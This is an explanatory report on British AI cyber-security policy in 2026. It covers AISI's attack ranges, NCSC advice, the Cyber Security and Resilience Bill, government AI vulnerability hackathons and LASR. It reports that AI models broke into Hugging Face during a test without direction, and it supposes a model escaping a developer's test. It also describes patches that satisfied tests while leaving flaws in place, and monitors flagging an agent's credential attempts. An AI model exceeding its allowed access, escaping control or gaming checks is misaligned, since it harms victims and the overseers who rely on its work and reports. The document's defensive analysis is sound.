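Real industrial equipment may also be easier to attack than its obscurity suggests. In *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ told BCS, the professional body for computing, that operators of national infrastructure widely use OT and control systems not originally designed with security in mind. In Booz Allen's tests, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own ordinary commands. This worked without new methods because many of the devices did little to check who was sending commands.

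People are already attacking industrial control systems. According to Help Net Security, in the six months to October 2026 attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. They show that some attackers want to cause physical disruption and can already do it, so a tool that reduced the expertise required could lead to more such attacks.

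### The case that it mainly tests IT skill

On a sceptical reading, the later checkpoint may have solved Cooling Tower mainly because it had become better at ordinary hacking. In April, the IT sections alone had stopped a model that could take over a simulated company. Even AISI describes the two ranges it had in May as "small, undefended enterprise networks", although one of them contains an industrial control system.

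An attack in Mexico followed a similar pattern. The industrial security company Dragos reported in May that an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several government organisations. The AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible way into OT, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. The AI helped on the IT side, but the case provides no evidence of what it could have done in the plant.

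A model that can plan an industrial attack can't necessarily carry it out. The security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, asking them to make decisions and plan attacks on water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. But the models sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access they didn't have. They also worked from information supplied by Frenos, which said its research did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

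Frenos found a large gap between closed and open-weight models. The best non-American open-weight model produced a workable plan in 36.2 per cent of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, but it based this on general security tasks and simulated networks and gives no separate figure for industrial systems. The lag in planning industrial attacks could be longer, though Frenos's percentages can't be converted into months.

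The sceptics are probably right that Cooling Tower is a poor test of specialised industrial knowledge. But if many controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them, an attacker with strong IT skills may already have most of what is needed to stop a process. Causing lasting damage despite safety systems and experienced operators is much harder, and Cooling Tower's published results are very weak evidence that a model could do it.

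### One industrial range and two office networks

As of early December 2026, AISI's latest published result for Cooling Tower was May's. Its published range results since April compare as follows.

| Publication, 2026 | Office networks | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| May, time horizons | The Last Ones: Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
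| July, open-weight models | The Last Ones: progress of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | No named result |
| July, joint test with CAISI | The Last Ones: Kimi K3 1 of 10 | No result |
| December, Astra models | Zero Energy: solved in every completed run | No result |

AISI has published results from one industrial range and two office ranges. More models are reported to have solved the office ranges than the industrial one. CAISI says four closed models had solved The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did, and two Astra models have since solved Zero Energy. Only Mythos Preview has a published success on Cooling Tower, the industrial range.

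AISI may have industrial results that it hasn't published separately. In July it said that the scores of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones were "broadly consistent across our other cyber ranges", without naming those ranges. The plural "ranges" means AISI had at least three in total by then, up from two in May. Cooling Tower may well have been one of the unnamed ranges.

AISI hasn't announced a new OT range either. It says it has built "a series of harder ranges" since April, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but it has named only Zero Energy. Mathur doesn't mention industrial equipment when describing AISI's plans for the next version.

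No title on AISI's website up to late October mentions another industrial test. This is fairly weak evidence that there are none, because AISI reported the first success on Cooling Tower in a post about time horizons, whose title didn't mention industrial systems. The harder ranges could also include an unnamed OT range.

The most obvious missing results are for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Cooling Tower. Both models repeatedly took over a better-defended office network, so they would probably get past the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April. Running them on Cooling Tower, a range AISI already has, would then test more directly what they could do with the industrial equipment.

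## How the NCSC turns test results into warnings and advice

When AISI released its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, the NCSC published a companion post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, on how British organisations should interpret them.

Ministers had given a similar warning in April, in an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven attacks. They cited AISI as the UK government's independent source on what frontier models can do, and told companies to plan for those abilities to grow rapidly over the next year. Haigh's post is more specific because he starts from a single test and draws conclusions about real networks.

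### What Haigh infers from Zero Energy

The Astra models took over a hardened simulated network without human help, and the NCSC thinks many live company networks may be less secure than that one. From this, Haigh concludes that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security.

This is a modest claim, since "some share" could mean only the companies with the worst security. AISI's test supports the first part of the argument. The second part depends on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly encounters, which outsiders can't check, but it is plausible because each year the NCSC deals with hundreds of organisations after something has gone wrong.

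Haigh also expects open-weight models with cyber skills similar to the Astra models' in 2027. He uses AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which he gives as four to six months (AISI's own report said four to seven). At that lag, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would arrive between January and March 2027. An equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, would arrive between March and May. His forecast of "during 2027" leaves ample room for delay, which is sensible because AISI has warned that the past lag may not hold after a large jump in ability.

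He also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The two views are compatible because a model that often defeats poorly monitored networks may still fail against a bank with a good security team.

### The advice in the post

Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His practical advice was to give attackers fewer openings, whether the attacker is a person or a model:

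- Take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and put the rest behind a login system or a company VPN (a private, encrypted connection).
- Keep a record of what remains connected and who owns it.
- Find and fix weaknesses in those systems within hours, not days.
- Watch continuously for signs of an intruder.
- Plan how to isolate and restore a compromised system while keeping critical services running.
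- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key held on a device, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

Given the test, continuous monitoring probably matters most, because nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders. The advice about administrators' accounts is also directly relevant, because the models' target was an administrator's credential.

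Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new, but said it had become more urgent. The April letter likewise recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The letter advised boards to follow the government's code on cyber governance, and companies to get Cyber Essentials certificates and sign up for the NCSC's Early Warning service.

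The advice is familiar, even though the test result was unprecedented, because the Astra models mostly did what skilled human attackers do, only faster and more cheaply. The same defences should therefore slow them down. The cut-off date for old risk analyses and the forecast for open-weight models are new, and both give organisations a deadline.

### How the NCSC makes its threat assessments

Haigh's post was a quick response to one result. The NCSC also publishes formal assessments, in which its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work, industry knowledge and open sources. One of its main public assessments of AI is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). It built on *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), which forecast that AI would almost certainly make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging over the following two years.

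Classified intelligence gives the analysts information that academics lack, but it also means readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The 2025 assessment contains no test results and doesn't mention AISI, so readers can't tell how much AISI's work influenced it.

The analysts express their confidence using the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for intelligence analysts across government. Each phrase in the yardstick, such as "likely", stands for a range of probabilities, so it should mean the same thing in every assessment. The table gives the ranges as they are usually published, with forecasts from the 2025 assessment.

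| Phrase | Probability | Forecast for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Attackers develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | About 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change |
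| Likely | About 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and specialised AI tools |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Faster exploitation of known flaws adds to the threat to CNI and its suppliers, particularly to OT with weaker security |
| Almost certain | About 95–100% | AI makes parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient |

Some of the phrases describe higher probabilities than a casual reader might expect. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, and something "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. An operator who planned for none of the unlikely events would regularly be unprepared.

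Haigh's "perhaps likely" is not one of the yardstick's terms, so it is not a formal estimate of 55 to 75 per cent.

### The 2025 forecasts and the events of 2026

Several of the forecasts are hard to test. The one about critical systems applies only if defences lag or stay the same, and "more effective" is not quantified. The forecast about fully automated attacks is the easiest to compare with events, and it now looks too cautious.

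The NCSC expected that advanced attacks would still need skilled people. By December 2026, the Astra models had carried out a large part of such an attack without help, though in a simulation and from a favourable starting position. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also describes a real case in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and gained access to its production database without an attacker directing them.

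Neither case strictly contradicts the forecast, which put the chance of such attacks at roughly one in three and was presumably about attackers who meant to cause harm. The publicly known attacks by states still involve people and machines working together, as the NCSC described. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The 2025 assessment described that kind of use well, but it underestimated how soon models could do more of the work alone.

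The forecast that AI would increase the number of attacks has some support too. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. That article gives no totals. Victims may have become quicker to suspect AI after a year of headlines about it, so reports could have risen faster than attacks.

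The evidence from the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is similarly uncertain. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, but 10 Downing Street said investigations were continuing. The department had taken services offline as a precaution but kept paying benefits, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

The May 2025 assessment is due for replacement under Haigh's rule about old risk analyses. The NCSC had a newer assessment by June 2026, when Horne gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in old technology in Britain's infrastructure.

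The NCSC's estimates for 2025 and 2026 can't be compared directly because they are about different things. The "realistic possibility" in 2025 (about 45 per cent) was that critical systems would become more vulnerable, while the 2026 estimate of "highly likely" (about 85 per cent) was about attackers using AI against them. The 2025 assessment had already called a greater threat to infrastructure highly likely.

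### What "State of the Cyber Nation" says about infrastructure

The NCSC published its annual report, *State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. It covers the year to the end of August. In that time, the NCSC helped with 337 of the attacks reported to it, and 80 of those were nationally significant.

The warning about infrastructure got most of the attention. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) and the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), had similar headlines. The underlying judgement is more precise: criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files or systems and demand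 payment to restore access.

That judgement would be correct even if the only attack were by criminals who used AI-written software to encrypt one hospital's office computers. This would be serious for patients, but much less severe than a power station shutting down. "Highly likely" implies an 80 to 90 per cent chance of some kind of attack on some part of the infrastructure, not of a particular operator losing control of its plant.

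The NCSC thinks it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. It also judges that China likely intends to use AI against critical services and is in the best position to do so. These judgements about China's intent and ability don't predict when it might attack.

Horne had warned in June that adversaries were already establishing footholds in the technology behind critical infrastructure so that they could cause mass disruption in a conflict. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed around three quarters were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A cheap, capable AI model could help a state find and keep more footholds.

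The report's account of how attacks begin is probably more useful to operators than its headline. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents started in one of four ways: a flaw in an application open to the public, a deceptive message, misuse of a genuine account, or a weakness in a remote access service. All four lead into ordinary IT. The figure isn't specific to infrastructure, but it suggests that most attackers would reach a water company's plant through its office IT, as in the invented example.

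Horne blames neglect more than AI for this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes his complaint about "tech on the cheap", meaning running systems that are no longer supported, postponing upgrades and buying services on price alone. His explanation is convincing, given how many known weaknesses remain unfixed, but it puts most of the responsibility on the organisations that are attacked. The companies that make insecure products and powerful models are also partly responsible, and Horne did criticise technology suppliers for not building in security from the start.

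The report also covers operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. The NCSC has cited the autumn's attacks on supermarket refrigeration as a warning about connected equipment. In October, attackers changed the controls at French stores so that some units rose above 50°C, and the shops had to throw food away. The attackers caused physical damage without needing to understand anything as complicated as a power station.

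### Guidance for operators of essential services

Cyber Essentials is the NCSC's starting point for every organisation, but Horne says it should not be the end goal, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Operators of essential services also have the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), whose four objectives are managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting incidents and limiting their effects. Assessors judge whether an operator achieves a set of outcomes under each objective, rather than whether it has bought particular products. This suits OT fairly well, because an operator that can't install modern security software on a controller may be able to protect it in another way.

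The CAF long predates today's frontier models. In November 2026 the NCSC added a scheme called Cyber Adversary Simulation, which approves companies to carry out realistic attacks on organisations that ask to be tested. The testers first research the organisation's technology and exposure, then design an attack based on what they find and try to reach agreed objectives. The NCSC intends the results to complement the CAF and to give regulators evidence about the sectors they oversee.

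Adversary simulations could fill a gap left by AISI's tests on invented networks, because they test an operator's own systems and staff. The scheme for these simulations is starting in a basic form while the NCSC gauges demand, so few operators are likely to have results soon.

Other guidance covers what to do after an attack succeeds. On 1 October, the NCSC published advice on reducing the risk of highly disruptive attacks, preparing for them and recovering from them. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) explains that recovery starts with the immediate response, moves on to the minimum the organisation needs to operate, and ends with a longer rebuild. The NCSC has also advised organisations to plan how they would carry on without their IT or OT and to rehearse isolating and rebuilding systems under pressure, according to Northdoor's *When the NCSC Says Act Now,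 Boards Should Listen*.

For a water company, that might mean checking whether staff could run the treatment works by hand for a week, and whether enough of them still know how. The exercise is useful whoever the attacker is, and it doesn't require forecasting what the next model will be able to do, which helps because such forecasts keep turning out too low.

### "Within hours" on industrial equipment

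Haigh's advice to fix weaknesses within hours applies to internet-connected systems, and it is ambitious even for those. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government's central service for monitoring weaknesses had helped cut the average time to fix them from 50 days to eight, which ministers presented as a success.

Installing updates quickly is usually unrealistic on industrial controllers. An update can require restarting the controller, which stops the process it runs. The operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and for the maker to confirm that the update won't change how the machine behaves. There may be no update for older equipment. Sam Thornton of Bridewell, a British cyber security consultancy, told ITPro that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls.

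Rushing can also do harm. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in OT "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He was talking about automated defences, but a hurried update that stops a pump can be just as disruptive.

Thornton instead suggests separating equipment that can't be patched safely from other systems, limiting access to it with firewalls and watching for unusual activity. This fits Haigh's advice to disconnect old systems, as long as "offline" means off the internet and not switched off. Disconnecting a plant may mean that engineers who used to fix faults from home have to drive there.

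The invented water company should aim to patch its public website, VPN and remote login service within hours, because anyone on the internet can reach them. The machine that connects the office to the plant should come next, perhaps within a day or two if the engineers can manage without it for an hour. The controllers can wait for the next planned shutdown, as long as the barrier in front of them works.

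Patching would not have been enough to stop the models in Booz Allen's laboratory, because they mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands. An update doesn't fix a default password or a controller designed to execute every command it receives. For much industrial equipment, blocking attackers' access matters more than quick patching.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

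This guidance doesn't set out what happens when an operator ignores it. Britain has placed legal duties on its most critical services since 2018, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen them. The UK government says the bill is meant to improve defences in water, energy, healthcare, transport and digital services. It would also bring more IT suppliers under the rules, which matters because attackers often reach a large organisation through a smaller company it trusts.

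The government first proposed AI changes to the Bill on 12 October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that he would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. The plans included ways to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the plan for placing no obligation on developers. She also told ITPro that incident reporting was still only under consideration and might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services. Under such a rule, if a model escaped from a developer's test and damaged a water company, the water company would have to report the incident, although the developer would know far more about the cause.

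A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. It is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and thinks this is too weak. He is the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, a security company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial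 interest in stricter rules.

If Smith is right, Polo's complaint that there was no new power over developers is out of date, and the government might sometimes be able to demand the kind of access that AISI now has to request. But a power to investigate does not itself require developers to test a model, report its failures or fix them, so they would not have to do anything until the government asked. The amendment addresses only part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism, and how much it addresses will depend on the later regulations.

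The clause also has limited relevance to the threat in Haigh's post. A criminal who tells a model to attack a power company hasn't lost control of the model, so an inquiry into lost control would not obviously cover the attack. The company would have to rely on the rest of the Bill, which deals with operators' own security.

MPs debated the Bill in late November, after the Lords added the clause on AI agents. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. That is a weakness in a system meant to give early warning. A company has little reason to report an embarrassing mistake that caused no damage, and the July attack on Hugging Face became public only because it had a victim.

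## Using frontier models to find weaknesses in government and infrastructure systems

In 2026 British officials also used frontier models to look for weaknesses in real government code and systems, hoping to repair them before attackers could use them. Testers built all the systems in AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges, so finding a weakness in one doesn't make any real system safer.

The fullest public account of this work is *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which began as a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. GC3 argued that tests in artificial environments give only a limited picture, because a model with a high benchmark score may still be poor at finding and fixing real flaws.

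### The government hackathons

GC3 held weekly hackathons for a month. Nine government organisations took part, and specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped. The teams searched public code repositories, which store a program's source code and the record of changes to it online. British government teams publish their code unless they have a good reason not to. Public code was a convenient place to start because it had been checked before publication, so the teams could send it to an AI company with little further review.

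GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. It hasn't published a list of the models, but one department used Claude. GC3 mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress but doesn't say whether the teams used them.

The choice of model may not have mattered much, because GC3 found that many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code when people had designed the task well. In *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, Infosecurity Magazine asked what the American export ban on Anthropic's models, then three days old, would mean for the hackathons. If GC3 is right, the teams could have switched to another company's model without losing much, which would make this work less vulnerable than AISI's testing to a sudden loss of access.

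The teams worked in different ways. One passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after it established that there was a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line, confirmed again that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false positives.

Another team started with conventional scanners, which look for known patterns such as a password left in a file. A model used the scanners' output as leads and read the source code. It then tried to combine separate weaknesses into a single route of attack, and checked whether each finding was viable. Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that everyone could examine their code the same way.

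The one serious flaw that GC3 describes in detail was in a repository supporting an important digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions, a service that runs routine jobs automatically when something happens to the code. An attack would have worked like this:

1. An outsider finds a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that is still open, and posts a specially written comment on it.
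2. The comment starts an automated job. GitHub normally restricts jobs that start from a stranger's pull request, but those restrictions don't apply here because a comment started the job.
3. The job copies text from the comment into its own settings, and a later step runs that text as a command.
4. The outsider can now run commands on the machine doing the job, and steal the passwords and access keys stored there.
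5. With those keys, the outsider may be able to approve changes to the code or give an accomplice the status of a trusted contributor.

Each part of this looks fairly harmless on its own. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to follow a comment's text through several files, which is tedious for a person but easy for a model.

### How many of the findings were real

The teams reported 407 findings. The worst could have let an attacker get past a login, see private data or run code on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. The tokens for the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs.

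GC3 hasn't published the number of real, previously unknown flaws. It must be lower than 407, because departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them. There is no count of false positives either.

A comparable project suggests that the number depends heavily on whether findings are counted before or after checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, only about one in twenty remained. If the 407 are raw findings, the number of real flaws could be quite small. More likely, they are what remained after some checking, since GC3 describes filtering and human review at length, but the teams may not all have applied the same standard.

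People had work to do before the scan as well as after it. They had to choose which repositories to search, break the job into narrow tasks and supply context that the code didn't contain. GC3 warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, so careless use of a model just moves the work onto an already stretched security team.

### The later totals

Narayan was referring to the same hackathons when he spoke in October of more than 400 flaws. On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported a much larger number, found in 18 departments. A DCMS spokesperson confirmed the number and called the pilot Project Dromos, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents that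 give an exact total of 1,352 vulnerabilities from two pilots covering 548 code repositories.

The 1,352 probably include the original 407, in which case the second pilot found 945. The government doesn't appear to have published a breakdown, so this is an inference from two details. GC3 announced in June that a second phase would follow with more departments, which would make two pilots. The coverage of Project Dromos also mentions a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed digital service, which sounds like the GitHub one.

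The rise from 407 to 1,352 doesn't mean that government code got worse, because the number of organisations had doubled and a longer search with more models will find more flaws in the same code.

### AISI's trial on its own cloud

AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to attack its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The models worked on a staging copy, a separate version for testing changes that held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* sometimes refers to "live systems", but the models never touched the version that researchers use. AISI says the weaknesses applied equally to both versions.

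The team compared three methods that needed increasing amounts of human time to set up.

| Method | What people did at the start | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Pointed a commercial coding agent at the code | The most reports rated "high" or "critical", many of them exaggerated |
| Attacking autonomously | Built a test that gave the model an ordinary researcher's access and a target | The five-step attack on other users' data |
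| Attacking with a human | Had a security researcher approve each action and pursue the best leads | The same underlying weakness |

Having the model read the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. Many of the flaws it reported were overstated or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by the engineers, and the code already dealt with others in places the model hadn't checked. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could reliably tell which reports mattered.

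The other two methods took more work to prepare but gave clearer results. When a model reaches forbidden data, it demonstrates that the weakness is real, so engineers don't have to debate its severity. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, so staff were again the main expense.

The trial also produced some evidence about detection, which Zero Energy could not provide. AISI's staging copy has the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag anything the autonomous agent did, but a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the agent, so it is unclear whether the more advanced system's alerts would have come early enough to do so.

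### Repairing what the models find

Models seem to be worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place.

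The researchers tested only six flaws and chose hard ones, so models may do better on routine repairs. They work for 1Password, a security company. They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. Despite these limits, that is a serious warning for infrastructure, where a faulty update can halt a physical process.

Finding flaws faster than people can fix them also causes problems. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

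### Plans for infrastructure

The government pilots searched departments' code, not the systems of power or water companies. Several plans would extend the work to infrastructure, but most had made little progress by early December 2026.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code-scanning pilots | GC3 | £24 million more for AI-powered defences | Two pilots reported, expansion announced |
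| Vulnerability Monitoring Service | Central government | Not stated | Working |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | Probably the NCSC | £70 million | Announced |
| Cyber Shield | NCSC and DCMS | £60 million for the first phase | In development |

The service already in operation is the least ambitious. It continuously scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies, according to Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%*. It has led to the faster repairs that ministers have praised, though only for some of the most serious weaknesses. There is no public sign that the service relies on frontier models.

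The £24 million will fund AI-powered defences for more government systems and services. Moise adds that the wider programme covers systems used by councils, schools and hospitals. Hospitals may therefore be the first part of the critical national infrastructure that the pilots reach.

The October budget package included investment in AI tools to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure. The Straits Times gives no separate sum for this, but ITPro describes the NERV Centre's purpose in almost the same words, so this investment is probably the £70 million for the centre. The money was part of the NCSC's Budget settlement, which suggests the NCSC will run the centre. No opening date has been reported.

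The Cyber Shield is a much bigger idea. Jarvis announced in April that the government was "laying the groundwork" for a system that could find and repair software flaws at machine speed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. He called it a "generational endeavour" and said buying off-the-shelf products would not be enough to protect the central pillars of the state. In July, Asokan (2026) reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* that the NCSC and DSIT planned to build it together and that it would look for weaknesses in old systems. DCMS has since taken over DSIT's share.

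The design has "red" agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents, which defend. Conventus Law says that the shield will first identify flaws and threats, then move towards automated repair. That order is sensible because the models' repairs have been poor. The NCSC has invited infrastructure operators, AI companies and universities to become partners. The project had started by the autumn, but there is no public evidence that it was protecting any operator's network.

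In the meantime, Narayan, Jarvis and the cyber minister at DCMS are leading what Narayan called the "urgent use" of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Private companies run much of Britain's infrastructure, and they would have to agree to let a model search their systems.

Infrastructure operators may well hesitate to share their code with AI companies. GC3's teams could send them public code with little review because anyone could already read it. A power company's code and network plans are secret for good reason, and the companies with the best models are American. GC3 planned to extend its second phase to closed-source code, which would have raised the same problem on a smaller scale, but it hasn't said how that work went.

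### Whether real systems show more about risk

GC3's argument for working on real code is partly convincing. Nobody planted the flaws in these repositories, so the findings can't result from how a tester designed the problem. They also show what an attacker could find by reading the same public code, at a cost most criminal groups could afford.

A flaw in source code is only a possible starting point for an attack. Another layer of protection may block the attacker, or the flaw may lead to a machine with nothing valuable on it. The hackathons didn't test whether a model could use any of the 407 findings to reach, say, a benefits database. Zero Energy is artificial, but the models there had to complete a long attack, so it is better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network. AISI's cloud trial comes closest to testing a complete attack on a real system. The models completed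 one on a faithful copy, although they started with a researcher's access.

A count of flaws also doesn't measure the level of risk. It leaves out everything the models missed, and a department with 50 trivial flaws may be safer than one with a single serious flaw.

Many attacks don't depend on hidden flaws in code. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the NCSC stressed that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks was not exploiting new kinds of weakness. A code scan would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The government hasn't said how attackers got into the Department for Work and Pensions in November, or whether that department was one of the 18 in the pilots, so it is unclear whether more scanning would have helped.

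The trials provide hardly any evidence about industrial systems. The published findings come from the code of government digital services and from one research platform. Makers of industrial controllers often keep their software closed, and an agent that probed a controller in use could interrupt the process it runs. An operator would do better to follow AISI's example and test the model on a copy of the system, with spare controllers and no water in the pipes.

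## What LASR researches and how it fits in

LASR mostly studies flaws in AI systems themselves, including those that organisations build into essential services, whereas the government pilots used AI to find flaws in ordinary software. LASR has published much less than AISI, and much of the public information about it consists of plans, calls for applicants and partnership announcements.

### How the partnership works

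LASR's members include the Foreign Office, GCHQ and the NCSC. DSIT was also a member until its break-up, and it is unclear which department has taken its place. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* mentions "strategic alignment with national objectives", which suggests that the government has a strong say in the priorities, but it doesn't explain who chooses the projects. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes a more practical role for the government, working with companies to turn research into tools with civilian and military uses.

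The research partners have different tasks, which Plexal's *LASR work commences* set out when the programme began:

- Five science departments at Oxford support a first group of ten doctoral students working on the security of AI. The university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies AI supply chains and how well countries prepare for attacks.
- The Alan Turing Institute looks for weaknesses in AI models and ways to detect interference with them. It also works with other universities in Britain and allied countries.
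- Queen's University Belfast brings companies and academics together to build and demonstrate security technology that uses AI.

Plexal handles relations with industry, including start-ups, large companies and investors. It runs programmes for small firms and provides a shared workspace in Stratford, east London.

The doctoral students may turn out to be one of LASR's more important investments, but even those who started in early 2025 would be unlikely to finish before 2028, because a British doctorate usually lasts three or four years. They would normally publish in academic journals and at conferences, where a reader might not notice the connection with LASR. LASR's website is also a poor guide to how much research is under way. In late May 2026, its home page still had Latin filler text where its doctoral opportunities should have been.

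### Public money meant to attract private money

LASR started with £8.22 million of public money. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* calls the funding model "catalytic": the government pays first and expects its investment to attract substantial participation from industry. A company might join to work with specialist researchers or in the hope of selling to the government later. Because it could contribute staff, equipment or mentoring as well as cash, its participation may be hard to value.

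The clearest success so far is Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment and security products, which became LASR's first technology partner in 2025, according to its *Strengthening AI Security*. Plexal reports that McFadden called the arrangement a "trailblazer" for others to follow. Neither company appears to have published the value of Cisco's contribution, and it is unclear how many others have followed.

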